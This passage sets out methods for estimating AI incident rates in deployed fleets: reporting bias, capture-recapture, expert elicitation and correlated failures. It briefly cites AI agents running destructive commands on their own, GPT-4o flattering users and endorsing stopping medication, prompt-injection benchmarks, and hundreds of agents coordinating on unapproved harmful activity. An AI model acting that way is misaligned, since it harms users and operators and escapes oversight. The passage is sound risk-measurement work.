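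The conclusion depends heavily on the reporting probability staying constant. If a well-publicised accident had doubled that probability in the meantime, the same reports would imply that the incident rate had fallen by 60%. If the host had halved it by moving the reporting form somewhere obscure, they would imply that the rate had risen by 60%.

Mengesha and colleagues turn this comparison into a general framework. The analyst estimates total harm and total exposure in each of two periods, using direct measurements if they exist, then combinations of partial sources, then expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. The result is one of four labels:

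| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

The framework's main case is the estimate for chatbots and self-harm from the first section. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues multiplied this by their estimates of US chatbot users, which rose from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They also inferred from OpenAI's test results that the share of poor responses fell from about 60% to 8%. The trend is labelled "mitigating" because the failure rate fell while exposure rose. Their simulation also gave some weight to no clear trend (32%) and to "escalating" (10%).

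News counts, by contrast, rose. After removing duplicates and summaries of wider patterns, Mengesha and colleagues found one individual case in the OECD monitor for 2024, which they counted as one harm, and three for 2025, which they counted as four. This fourfold rise in harms is less alarming than it looks, because the cases involve suicide, violence or physical self-harm and are a tiny, unusual fraction of the millions of conversations in the estimate. Press attention to lawsuits against chatbot companies may also have made such cases more likely to appear in the news.

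The framework did less well with deliberate attacks. It could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported. Accidents in a host's own fleet should be easier, since the host can at least count the sessions.

### Finding failures that nobody had tested for

A single well-documented report proves that a failure can happen, whatever the reporting probability. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users began to complain that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses the episode to argue for permanent channels through which people can report problems with a specific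 system. The complaints about GPT-4o reached OpenAI because they spread on social media, and complaints about a less striking fault might not have spread.

Reports can also expose gaps in a test. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks on AI agents. Every case in InjecAgent involves hidden instructions from an attacker. The registry also includes 92 failures without any attacker, such as agents running destructive commands on their own. A host that tested its deployments only with InjecAgent would learn nothing about the accidental deletions in the invented fleet. The 92 records can't be used to estimate how common such accidents are, but they are a good reason to write tests for them.

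### Comparing groups of deployments

Reports can help a host find groups with unusually high incident rates, even when it can't estimate the rates themselves. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the population that uses the system. If a group supplies $\beta$ times as many reports as its size would suggest, and its ratio of reports to incidents is at most $b$ times the overall ratio, then

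$$\frac{\text{group's incident rate}}{\text{average incident rate}} \ge \frac{\beta}{b}$$

For example, if a group supplies 1.75 times its share of reports and no group over-reports by more than 25%, the group's incident rate must be at least $1.75/1.25 = 1.4$ times the average.

Group C has 10% of the fleet's sessions and, with the reporting probabilities in the earlier table, supplies 40 of the 235 reports, or 17%, so $\beta$ is 1.7. If the host is confident that operators in group C report incidents at most 1.25 times as readily as the average, it can conclude that the group's incident rate is at least 1.36 times the fleet's, leaving aside chance variation in the counts. The true ratio is 4.3, which the method understates because these operators report far less readily than the average.

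A mistaken assumption about $b$ can lead the host to accuse operators falsely. If a small group of careful operators had an average incident rate but reported 20% of its incidents while other operators reported 5%, it would supply about four times its share of reports. A host that assumed $b = 1.25$ would conclude that the group's incident rate was at least 3.2 times the average, and it could not detect the error from the reports alone.

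The method allows for chance by using a *sequential test*, which checks the evidence after every new report and limits the overall risk of a false alarm. Dai and colleagues tried it on past US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for any group that accounted for more than twice its share of reports. Three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34, 61 and 69 reports, all received by 28 March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk.

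This is quick, but Dai and colleagues knew in advance which side effect to examine and could estimate how many people in each group had received the vaccine. A host has the equivalent figures for its own customers, but the publisher of an open-weight model doesn't, so it can't tell whether a fine-tuned version has many reports because it is dangerous or because many people use it.

Dai and colleagues also show how to calculate a group's actual incident rate, but this requires the group's rates of true and false reporting, which again must come from a source other than the reports.

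### Estimating what two lists both missed

*Capture-recapture* can use two incomplete lists of incidents to estimate how many are on neither. Biologists first used it to count animals. They caught and marked some, released them, then caught a second batch and counted how many had marks.

Suppose the host's monitoring software flags incidents independently of the reports, and its staff confirm 940 of them. Of the 235 reported incidents, 47 are also on the monitoring list, so the software caught 20% of the incidents that operators reported. If it also catches 20% of those that nobody reports, then 940 is 20% of the total. In general, for lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ incidents that share $m$,

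$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{235 \times 940}{47} = 4{,}700$$

This is the *Lincoln–Petersen estimator*. The two lists contain 1,128 different incidents, so about 3,572 of the estimated 4,700 are on neither. Of the 940 incidents on the monitoring list, 47 were also reported, which gives an estimated reporting probability of 5%.

Doerfler, Mao and colleagues describe Chapman's less biased version of the estimator (*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, 2025). Here it gives about 4,630 incidents with a standard error of 575, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 3,500 to 5,750. That interval is a little narrower than the one from testing 200 deployments, but it depends on the two lists being independent.

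The two lists are often not independent, because serious incidents are more likely to appear on both. Suppose one incident in ten is serious. Operators report 35% of serious incidents and 1.7% of the others, while the software catches 50% of serious incidents and 17% of the others. The lists would still contain 235 and 940 incidents on average, but they would share 94 instead of 47. The estimate would halve to 2,350, although the true total is still 4,700. The standard error would also fall, to about 175, so the host would be more confident in a much less accurate estimate.

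If the host records severity, it can correct the estimate in this example by estimating serious incidents and other incidents separately. The two estimates are 470 and 4,230, which add up to the right total. This works only if severity accounts for all the dependence between the lists. Dependence can also make the estimate too high. For example, if operators don't report incidents that the software has already alerted them to, the overlap between the lists will be too small.

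Matching errors have a similar effect. If the host fails to recognise ten of the 47 shared incidents because a report and an alert describe them differently, the estimate rises to about 5,970. The method fails if some incidents have no chance of appearing on at least one list, such as a leak that neither the operator nor the software could detect.

These problems rule out most uses of the public collections. Every incident in MIT's tracker is also in the AI Incident Database, so treating them as two lists in the formula would give an estimate of zero incidents missing from the database. Kumar and colleagues likewise warn that the duplicates among their 602 candidates can't be used to estimate how many events were never disclosed, because their sources overlap and were not random samples.

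The most reliable way to secure independence is to make one list a random sample, which Doerfler and colleagues call an *anchor stream*. The other list then doesn't need to be representative. They applied this method to breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta by checking the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients against existing reports.

### Actions that no log recorded

A host's monitoring software can only find incidents that left a record, and logs are often incomplete. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested whether capture-recapture can estimate how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from the logs. It includes only actions that change something or send data out, and most of these are harmless.

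Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions through two separate processes and kept an exact count of the actions for comparison. Three records captured some of the actions: the log of the process making each request, the log of the system receiving it, and the final state of the environment, including outgoing messages. During each run, he shut down the software that carried the two logs and restarted it 15 to 45 seconds later. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in none of the three records.

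He had planned 300 runs under these conditions and excluded 23 for technical faults before analysing the results. In 269 of the other 277 (97%), the method's 95% interval contained the true number of actions. This met the target he had registered in advance, that the method demonstrably succeed at least 90% of the time. If the 23 excluded runs count as failures, the method succeeded in 269 of 300 (89.7%), which does not show that it met the target.

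The stricter figure is probably too harsh. Most of the exclusions coincided with the laptop going to sleep or running low on battery, and the interval was correct in 19 of the 20 excluded runs that left a full record. A more important limitation is that all the runs used one experimental setup and the same 216 recorded sessions.

The record of the final state was essential. With only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outage had removed actions from both. In Theodoro's other experiments, which used complete logs and simulated the losses, the method failed without any warning in its output:

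| What went wrong | Share of 95% intervals containing the true number |
|---|---|
| Analyst matched records by what the action did, not by an exact identifier | 89% in one environment, 40% in another |
| Agent used a batch tool whose individual actions no log listed | 76% |
| Logs lost 20% more of the actions that the final state could not show | 19% |
| Logs lost actions in blocks of 12 | 56% |

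Theodoro derives six conditions for relying on the method:

1. No trusted counter numbers every action. If there is one, the analyst can simply read it.
2. The analyst can match records of the same action exactly.
3. At least two logs list each action separately, whichever route it takes, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
4. One record is of a different kind from the others, as the final state is from the two logs.
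5. The actions that the logs lost together are as visible in that record as the rest.
6. The interval allows for losses in blocks.

An analyst has to check these conditions by examining how the logging works, not by looking at the estimate. The fourth and fifth conditions matter just as much for lists of incidents. Customer complaints and reports to a regulator both depend on somebody noticing the harm, so they aren't independent lists. Complaints and automatic alerts are a better pair, as long as the alerts catch the incidents that customers overlook as reliably as the ones they notice.

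### Who has to report incidents

Legal reporting requirements could supply better data, but those in force apply to few of the people who fine-tune models or build agents. The table shows the legal position as of December 2026.

| Duty | Status | Who must report | Covers ordinary fine-tuners? | Asks for exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | No | No |
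| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Not normally | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Postponed with the other high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Yes, if their system is high-risk | No |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include catastrophic harm and a loss of control that causes death or injury, but would not include an agent deleting a customer's files.

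A frontier developer under this law is one that has trained, or intends to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The total includes any fine-tuning the developer applies to an earlier model, but a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts uses a tiny fraction of that amount. The original developer might still have to report a critical incident in the firm's version if it found out, since the duty covers incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models. For less powerful models, the law only encourages developers to report. Members of the public can also submit reports through a portal on the page of Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

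The state's form has to ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. It doesn't have to ask how many people used the model or how often. The reports are confidential, but the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Those summaries may show whether reports are becoming more common, but calculating a rate would also require usage figures from the developers.

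New York's law is similarly narrow. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Mengesha and colleagues note that the law doesn't require the reports to be made public.

The EU's Article 73 could extend incident reporting to many more companies, but its duties have not started. It would require a firm that builds a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, on another company's model to report serious incidents itself. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Older accounts, including Santoro's from April 2026, give the earlier starting date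 of August 2026. The amendment did not postpone Article 55, which places the reporting duty on a model's provider and not on the companies that deploy it.

Article 72 of the AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how their products perform in use, which could include usage figures. Mengesha and colleagues point out, however, that the Act doesn't specify how to analyse the data. A host doesn't need to wait for these laws. If its reporting form records which deployment an incident came from, it can add that deployment's session count from its billing records.

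## Using expert judgement where data are missing

A host with 235 incident reports may be unable to measure the probability that an incident gets reported. It can then fall back on expert elicitation, which means asking people who know the field structured questions.

The host may have to ask about four quantities:

- the reporting probability
- the use of unseen deployments, such as monthly sessions on copies of an open-weight model that companies run on their own servers
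- the chance that an error becomes harm, since deleting the wrong folder does little damage if there is a backup
- severity, meaning the cost of an incident that does cause harm

### Asking for parts instead of the total

Almost nobody has experience of a whole fleet, so it is better to ask experts about the parts they know, even though asking for the fleet total would be quicker. A support manager may know how often customers complain, and an insurance claims handler may know what lost files cost. Suppose the experts' answers imply 4,700 incidents a month, of which 10% cause harm costing $2,000 each. The monthly loss is then $940,000. Separate estimates also let the host find and check the source of a disagreement, which it could not do with two conflicting guesses at the total. If another expert puts the share that cause harm at 20%, the host can see that the experts disagree about how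 many operators keep backups, and it can ask a hundred operators whether they do.

Disease surveillance has a similar problem with missing reports. *Assessment of the Current Surveillance System for Human Leptospirosis in Ecuador* modelled the surveillance system with several parameters and used expert estimates of the lowest, highest and best value of each.

Splitting a quantity into too many parts can make the estimate worse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a detailed model will miss some of the ways an event can happen, whereas an expert judging the overall outcome may allow for them without listing them. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for each small step, in which case their combined answers don't describe a coherent scenario. Splitting also adds possible correlations between parameters. *Open Problems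 in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, while ten parameters form 45. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent.

### The IDEA procedure

The AI studies below use a procedure called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a version of the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. It has four steps:

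1. Each expert studies the question and gives a private first estimate.
2. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts discuss their evidence and reasons.
3. Each expert privately gives a second, final estimate.
4. The analyst combines the final estimates with a formula.

The experts don't have to reach a consensus, because requiring one might favour whoever argued most confidently. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average.

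Each estimate consists of four answers. For the reporting probability, the facilitator would ask:

1. What is the lowest plausible share of incidents that operators report?
2. What is the highest plausible share?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true share lies between your lowest and highest values?

Letting experts choose their own confidence level reduces overconfidence, according to earlier research cited in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018). The analyst then rescales every range to the same confidence level, usually 80%, so that the experts can compare them. If an expert is 60% confident that the share lies between 3% and 8%, with a best estimate of 5%, the analyst multiplies the distance from 5% to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of 2.3% to 9%.

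Hemming and colleagues tested the procedure on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, all about quantities that monitoring programmes would measure within months. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups. The groups' pooled answers were almost always better than individuals' answers, and they improved further in the second round. Part of the benefit came from clearing up misunderstandings. After the discussion, one participant lowered an estimate from 60 starfish per survey tow to 0.6, and the later count was 0.14. Hemming and colleagues found no clear differences in performance attributable to participants' backgrounds, which is a reason for a host to be wary of relying on one eminent specialist.

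### From an answer to a prior

To use an expert's answer in a calculation, the analyst turns it into a probability distribution. A *beta distribution* suits a share such as the reporting probability, because it cannot go below 0 or above 1. The beta distribution with parameters 4 and 70 fits the answer from the expert above well, with a median of 5% and about 81% of the probability between 2.3% and 9%. As a prior, it has roughly the same weight as a check of 74 incidents that found reports for four of them, so the results of a modest audit would soon outweigh it when the host updated the prior.

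This conversion requires the analyst to make a choice that the expert didn't make. Hemming and colleagues warn that the four questions don't specify whether the best estimate is a mean, a median or the most likely value, or how the remaining 20% of the probability is split between the two sides of the interval. If the analyst treats 5% as the most likely value instead of the median, the mean of the fitted distribution rises from 5.4% to about 6.2%. The host can avoid the ambiguity by telling experts which value it wants.

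Quantities with no natural upper limit, such as monthly sessions, need a different curve. Murray, Barrett and colleagues use the *PERT distribution*, a beta distribution stretched between a minimum $a$ and a maximum $b$. If the most likely value is $m$, the mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Suppose an expert thinks an unseen deployment most likely has 1,000 sessions a month, but could have anywhere between 100 and 50,000. The mean is about 9,000, which is higher than the most likely value almost entirely because of the maximum. Doubling the maximum would almost double the mean, although the expert has probably thought least carefully about that number.

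Severity is even harder to estimate, because a few incidents may account for most of the cost. If 999 incidents cost $1,000 each and one costs $10 million, the average is about $11,000. An expert who has handled only typical cases would greatly underestimate it. The host should therefore ask experts separately how often very expensive incidents occur.

### Three experts and 235 reports

Suppose three experts put the reporting probability at 2%, 5% and 12%. The estimated number of incidents depends on how the host combines their answers:

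| Rule | Reporting probability | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the three probabilities | 6.3% | 3,700 |
| Median | 5% | 4,700 |
| Geometric mean (the cube root of their product) | 4.9% | 4,800 |
| Convert each probability to a number of incidents, then average | – | 6,100 |

The 12% answer has the most influence on the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. If the host converts the probabilities to incident counts before taking the arithmetic mean, the 2% answer has the most influence, because it implies 11,750 incidents. The geometric mean gives 4,800 incidents in either order, which makes it a reasonable choice for a single typical figure when experts disagree by large factors.

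If the host thinks each of the three experts is equally likely to be right, it should budget for the expected number of incidents, which is 6,100. It should also keep the experts' answers separate for as long as possible, because they imply anything from 2,000 to 11,750 incidents and an average doesn't show that range. A simulation can keep them separate by using one randomly chosen expert's answer in each round.

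If the experts have estimated several quantities, each round of the simulation should pick one expert and use all of that expert's answers. Someone who thinks operators report little may also think operators keep few backups, and mixing answers from different people would lose that correlation. If three quantities are each uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 7 when the errors are independent and 27 when they all go in the same direction.

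### Weighting experts by their record

Weighting experts equally ignores the possibility that one is much better than the others. *Cooke's method*, also called the classical model, checks for this by asking the experts questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. ISPOR's *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a report on healthcare decisions, lists Cooke's method and IDEA among five commonly used protocols.

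For each test question, experts give a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the truth 90% of the time. The calibration score $C_e$ of expert $e$ is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An information score $I_e$ rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can win by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The weight is

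$$w_e \propto C_e \times I_e$$

with a weight of zero for anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen threshold.

An expert's weight usually depends more on calibration than on how narrow their ranges are. On ten questions, an expert with one true value below their ranges and one above can score about 0.83 for calibration, while an expert with three below and three above can score about 0.002. If both gave equally narrow ranges, the first would get more than 400 times the weight of the second.

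In the example, the weights could change the answer a lot. If the expert who said 2% gets 60% of the weight, the one who said 5% gets 30% and the one who said 12% gets 10%, the expected number of incidents is about 8,700. If the 60% and 10% weights are swapped, it is about 3,800.

Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies which found that weighting experts by their performance can improve group judgements. But the gain isn't always visible. In a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, the performance-weighted median for 2050 under strong warming was close to the equally weighted one.

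An expert's score on a short test can easily be misleading. Suppose one expert's 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time and another's only 60%. On ten questions, the first has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right, and the second has a 17% chance of getting eight or more. The test may also measure the wrong skill. A host could ask about reporting rates among customers whose incidents it has already audited, but doing well on those questions may be weak evidence that an expert can estimate reporting rates among strangers running an open-weight model. With three experts and a handful of questions, weighting the experts equally seems safer than weighting them by score. A host that repeats the exercise every quarter could build a record long enough to improve on equal weights.

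### AI risk models built on expert estimates

An early pilot shows how much experts can disagree about the same evidence. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed at creating malware with an AI model's help. The baseline without AI was 25%. The experts saw five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, and for each one assumed it was the hardest the model could solve. They estimated the chance at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that had mastered the benchmark.

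Nine experts took part, but two left early and two others had misunderstood the question, leaving only five complete sets of answers. The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. One thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The other thought that performance on tidy exercises is weak evidence of how much a model would help with the messy work of building real malware. More testing on the same benchmark would not settle this disagreement. After the discussion cleared up some confusion, one expert lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%.

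Later that year, a larger project modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculated the expected annual loss from each as

$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

The chance that the attack would succeed was the product of the chances of completing each step. Two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench (a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities), served as indicators of the AI's abilities.

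The team invited 43 experts, and nine agreed to estimate one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. The scenario had ten uncertain factors, and each expert had to estimate every factor at five levels of AI capability, for a total of 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, a range, a confidence level and reasons. The experts went through two rounds, which took weeks or months of part-time work.

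The team fitted a distribution to each answer and combined them with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each round, the simulation picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Usage is also a quantity, so a host that asks experts to estimate how much unseen deployments are used may get similarly varied answers.

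Asking people about all nine scenarios would have cost too much, so for the other eight the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts, and one human expert reviewed the results. In two scenarios, the estimated loss with the AI of the time was lower than with no AI. This was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the skewed ones in the no-AI estimate, which lowered the mean. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

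### Language models as the panel

Using language models in place of human experts would make elicitation cheap enough to cover hundreds of parameters. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested panels of five simulated experts on questions with known answers. In one test, the panel estimated an AI agent's hidden score on a cybersecurity benchmark from the other agents' scores. On three benchmarks, the estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average and correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98.

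Most of that accuracy disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks. The correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. A language model's training data will not include anything about a customer's private fine-tune, so a panel asked about one may do little better than the panels did without the names. The panels were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

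Lorenz and Fritz compared the models with human panels from three studies on quantities that nobody can check. On the malware question from the pilot, the two human groups differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from the higher group by only 5. On the ransomware scenario, the models' probabilities were close to the human medians, but their estimates of the numbers of attackers and attempts differed more. In the sea-level study, both models' medians for 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure of 120. Agreement with the panels is weak evidence that the models are accurate, since the panels may be wrong.

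One disagreement came from a misreading of the question. The briefing for the ransomware scenario said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. Most of the simulated experts started from the product of these numbers, although the question was about the amount paid by victims who do pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. Asking a language model again takes almost no effort, whereas a human panel would have to reconvene.

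Giving one model several personas adds little variety. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 points, and by only 0.5 points after they saw a summary of the group's answers. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points after seeing the summary. A host that uses language models should therefore include several from different developers, and compare their first answers before any discussion.

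### Overconfidence, shared sources and false precision

Overconfidence can make an estimate look much more certain than it is. Suppose an expert gives an 80% range of 2.5% to 10% for the reporting probability, which implies between 2,350 and 9,400 incidents. If this expert's 80% ranges contain the truth only half the time on test questions, the range should be nearly twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, or about 1.3% to 19%. That implies roughly 1,300 to 17,500 incidents.

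Adding experts helps less than it seems to if they all rely on the same sources. When the errors of any two experts have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ experts is only as precise as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine experts are worth 1.8, and no number of experts can be worth more than two. The host should look for people with different evidence, such as an incident responder, an insurer and an operator, even if some of them know less about AI.

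The briefing can also shift every expert's estimates in the same direction. To test whether an expert would accept the numbers in a draft model, Murray, Barrett and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they gave a reviewer, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one reviewer, who knew the subject well. Someone estimating the use of deployments they cannot see would have much less to check a false number against.

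A more general objection is that elicitation makes guesses look like measurements. In the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants worried that a detailed model built on poor data would seem more accurate than it is. They preferred to combine several weak sources and aim for the right order of magnitude. By that standard, the host should report its three experts' answers as "roughly 2,000 to 12,000 incidents", not as 6,136.

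Leaving an uncertain quantity out of a calculation still assigns it a value. Murray, Quarks and colleagues left out the chance that an AI model's safeguards would stop an attacker, so their calculation gives the same result as if safeguards never worked. They argue that determined attackers could get past the safeguards of the time. Similarly, a host that publishes its 235 reports as the number of incidents assumes a reporting probability of 100%, which none of its experts would accept. If it leaves unseen deployments out of the fleet total, it assumes that nobody uses them.

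## Allowing for faults that many deployments share

A host that treats its deployments as independent assumes that no single fault will affect many of them at once. This assumption barely changes the expected total number of incidents, but it can lead the host to underestimate how many will occur in the worst months.

Suppose one fleet has about 4,700 incidents every month. Another has about 4,460 in 99 months out of 100, and about 28,100 in the hundredth, when a bad update reaches every deployment. Both average about 4,700 a month. A host that watched the second fleet for two years would have a 79% chance of seeing only ordinary months, and so would probably conclude that it was slightly safer than the first.

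Agents have already failed in large numbers at once. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites the 2026 Hugging Face hack, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved. Few of the agents refused.

### What deployments have in common

The most obvious shared cause is the base model. Bengio and colleagues point out that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. But a weakness present since release mostly raises the average rate, which the host's tests already measure. A month can be unusually bad only if something changes, such as when the provider updates the model. For example, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users.

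Agents also share tools. If someone tampers with a popular software package, every agent that installs it is exposed, whatever model it runs on. A host's safety filter may protect thousands of deployments, and they all lose that protection if the filter fails. An attacker who finds a prompt that works on one model can also try it on related models.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which looks at these risks from an insurer's side, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have 80% of the market for foundation models. It adds that each provider maintains several model families, which fail in different ways, and that this mitigates the risk. However, even a new model without any fault can change the risk everywhere, because agents built on it can do more.

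### How a common factor widens the range

Let $F$ be a random number that multiplies every deployment's incident rate in a given month. It has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $c$. If the fleet's expected total is $T$, then in a month with a known $F$ the count is Poisson with mean $FT$, and its variance is also $FT$. Across all months, the variance of the count is the average of that variance plus the variance of the mean:

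$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{count}) = \operatorname{E}[FT] + \operatorname{Var}(FT) = T + c^2T^2$$

The table compares the invented fleet with one ten times as large.

| $c$ | Standard deviation, 4,700 expected | As a share of the total | Standard deviation, 47,000 expected | As a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 1.5% | 217 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 475 | 10% | 4,705 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2,350 | 50% | 23,500 | 50% |

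A larger fleet is more predictable when its deployments share no common factor, but a common factor keeps the relative spread at or above $c$ however many deployments the host adds.

The standard deviation doesn't determine how bad the worst months are. In the fleet with the bad update, $c$ is about 0.5, and the worst 1% of months have about 28,100 incidents. If $F$ followed a gamma distribution with the same $c$, the worst 1% of months would average about 13,400. An insurer would need much larger reserves for the fleet with the bad update.

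Even a tiny correlation matters in a large fleet. By the formula used earlier for experts who share sources, 5,550 deployments with a pairwise correlation of 0.01 have the averaging power of

$$\frac{5{,}550}{1 + 5{,}549 \times 0.01} \approx 98$$

independent ones, and no number of deployments could be worth more than 100. Nobody could detect this correlation by comparing two deployments, which would take roughly 38,000 months of data. It shows up in totals. If every deployment in group C had the group's average rate, a correlation of 0.01 between their monthly counts would raise the standard deviation of the group's total from 45 to about 320.

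### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have dealt with shared faults for decades, because a backup pump is of little use if the same flood disables both pumps. They call the failure of both pumps from one cause a *common-cause failure*. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million attempts. If 10% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, the pumps fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often.

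That 10% is the $\beta$ in the *beta-factor model*. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, this basic model assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat write that it became the de facto choice because IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, covers it.

The assumption is reasonable for two pumps but extreme for 5,550 deployments. Suppose 5% of the invented fleet's incidents, or 235 a month on average, come from common causes. If each common-cause event causes one incident in every deployment, one will occur about every two years, and the standard deviation of the monthly total will be about 1,140. If each event affects only 50 deployments, about five will occur a month, and the standard deviation will be about 130. The host therefore needs to know both $\beta$ and how many deployments a typical event affects.

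More detailed models estimate how often an event disables two components, three components and so on. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants mostly use these models. A host could instead group events into broad bands by the share of deployments they reach, such as up to 1%, 1% to 10%, and more than 10%.

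### Common shocks and contagion

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies similar ideas to fleets of AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve, but the views are their own. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers are illustrative.

In their model, each agent has its own random harm, with mean $\mu$. With probability $p$, a shock such as a bad model update also strikes the whole fleet and adds an average of $M$ to each agent's harm. They measure the risk by *expected shortfall*, the average over the worst outcomes, here the worst share $1-\tau$. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches

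$$\frac{Mp}{1-\tau} + \mu$$

provided that $p$ is no larger than $1-\tau$. The ordinary expected harm is only $Mp + \mu$. In their example, $M$ is 1, $\mu$ is 0.15, and the shock has a 3% chance. It accounts for three-fifths of the worst 5% of outcomes, so the expected shortfall is $0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75$, compared with an expected harm of 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shock, the expected shortfall falls towards the ordinary average as the fleet grows.

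The same formula applies to the two fleets at the start of this section. In the fleet with the bad update, the worst 5% of months average about 9,200 incidents before counting noise is added. In the steady fleet, they average about 4,840.

Agents can also pass problems to one another, for example through shared passwords. Nagaraj and Lee define a branching ratio, here $R$, as an agent's average number of connections times the chance that a compromise passes along each one. If $R$ is below 1, outbreaks stay small. Above 1, an outbreak can reach a share $S$ of a large fleet, where

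$$S = 1 - e^{-RS}$$

With $R = 2$, that share is about 80%. Dividing the fleet into four isolated segments limits an outbreak that starts in one segment to about 20% of the fleet, but an attacker who can start an outbreak in every segment still reaches about 80%.

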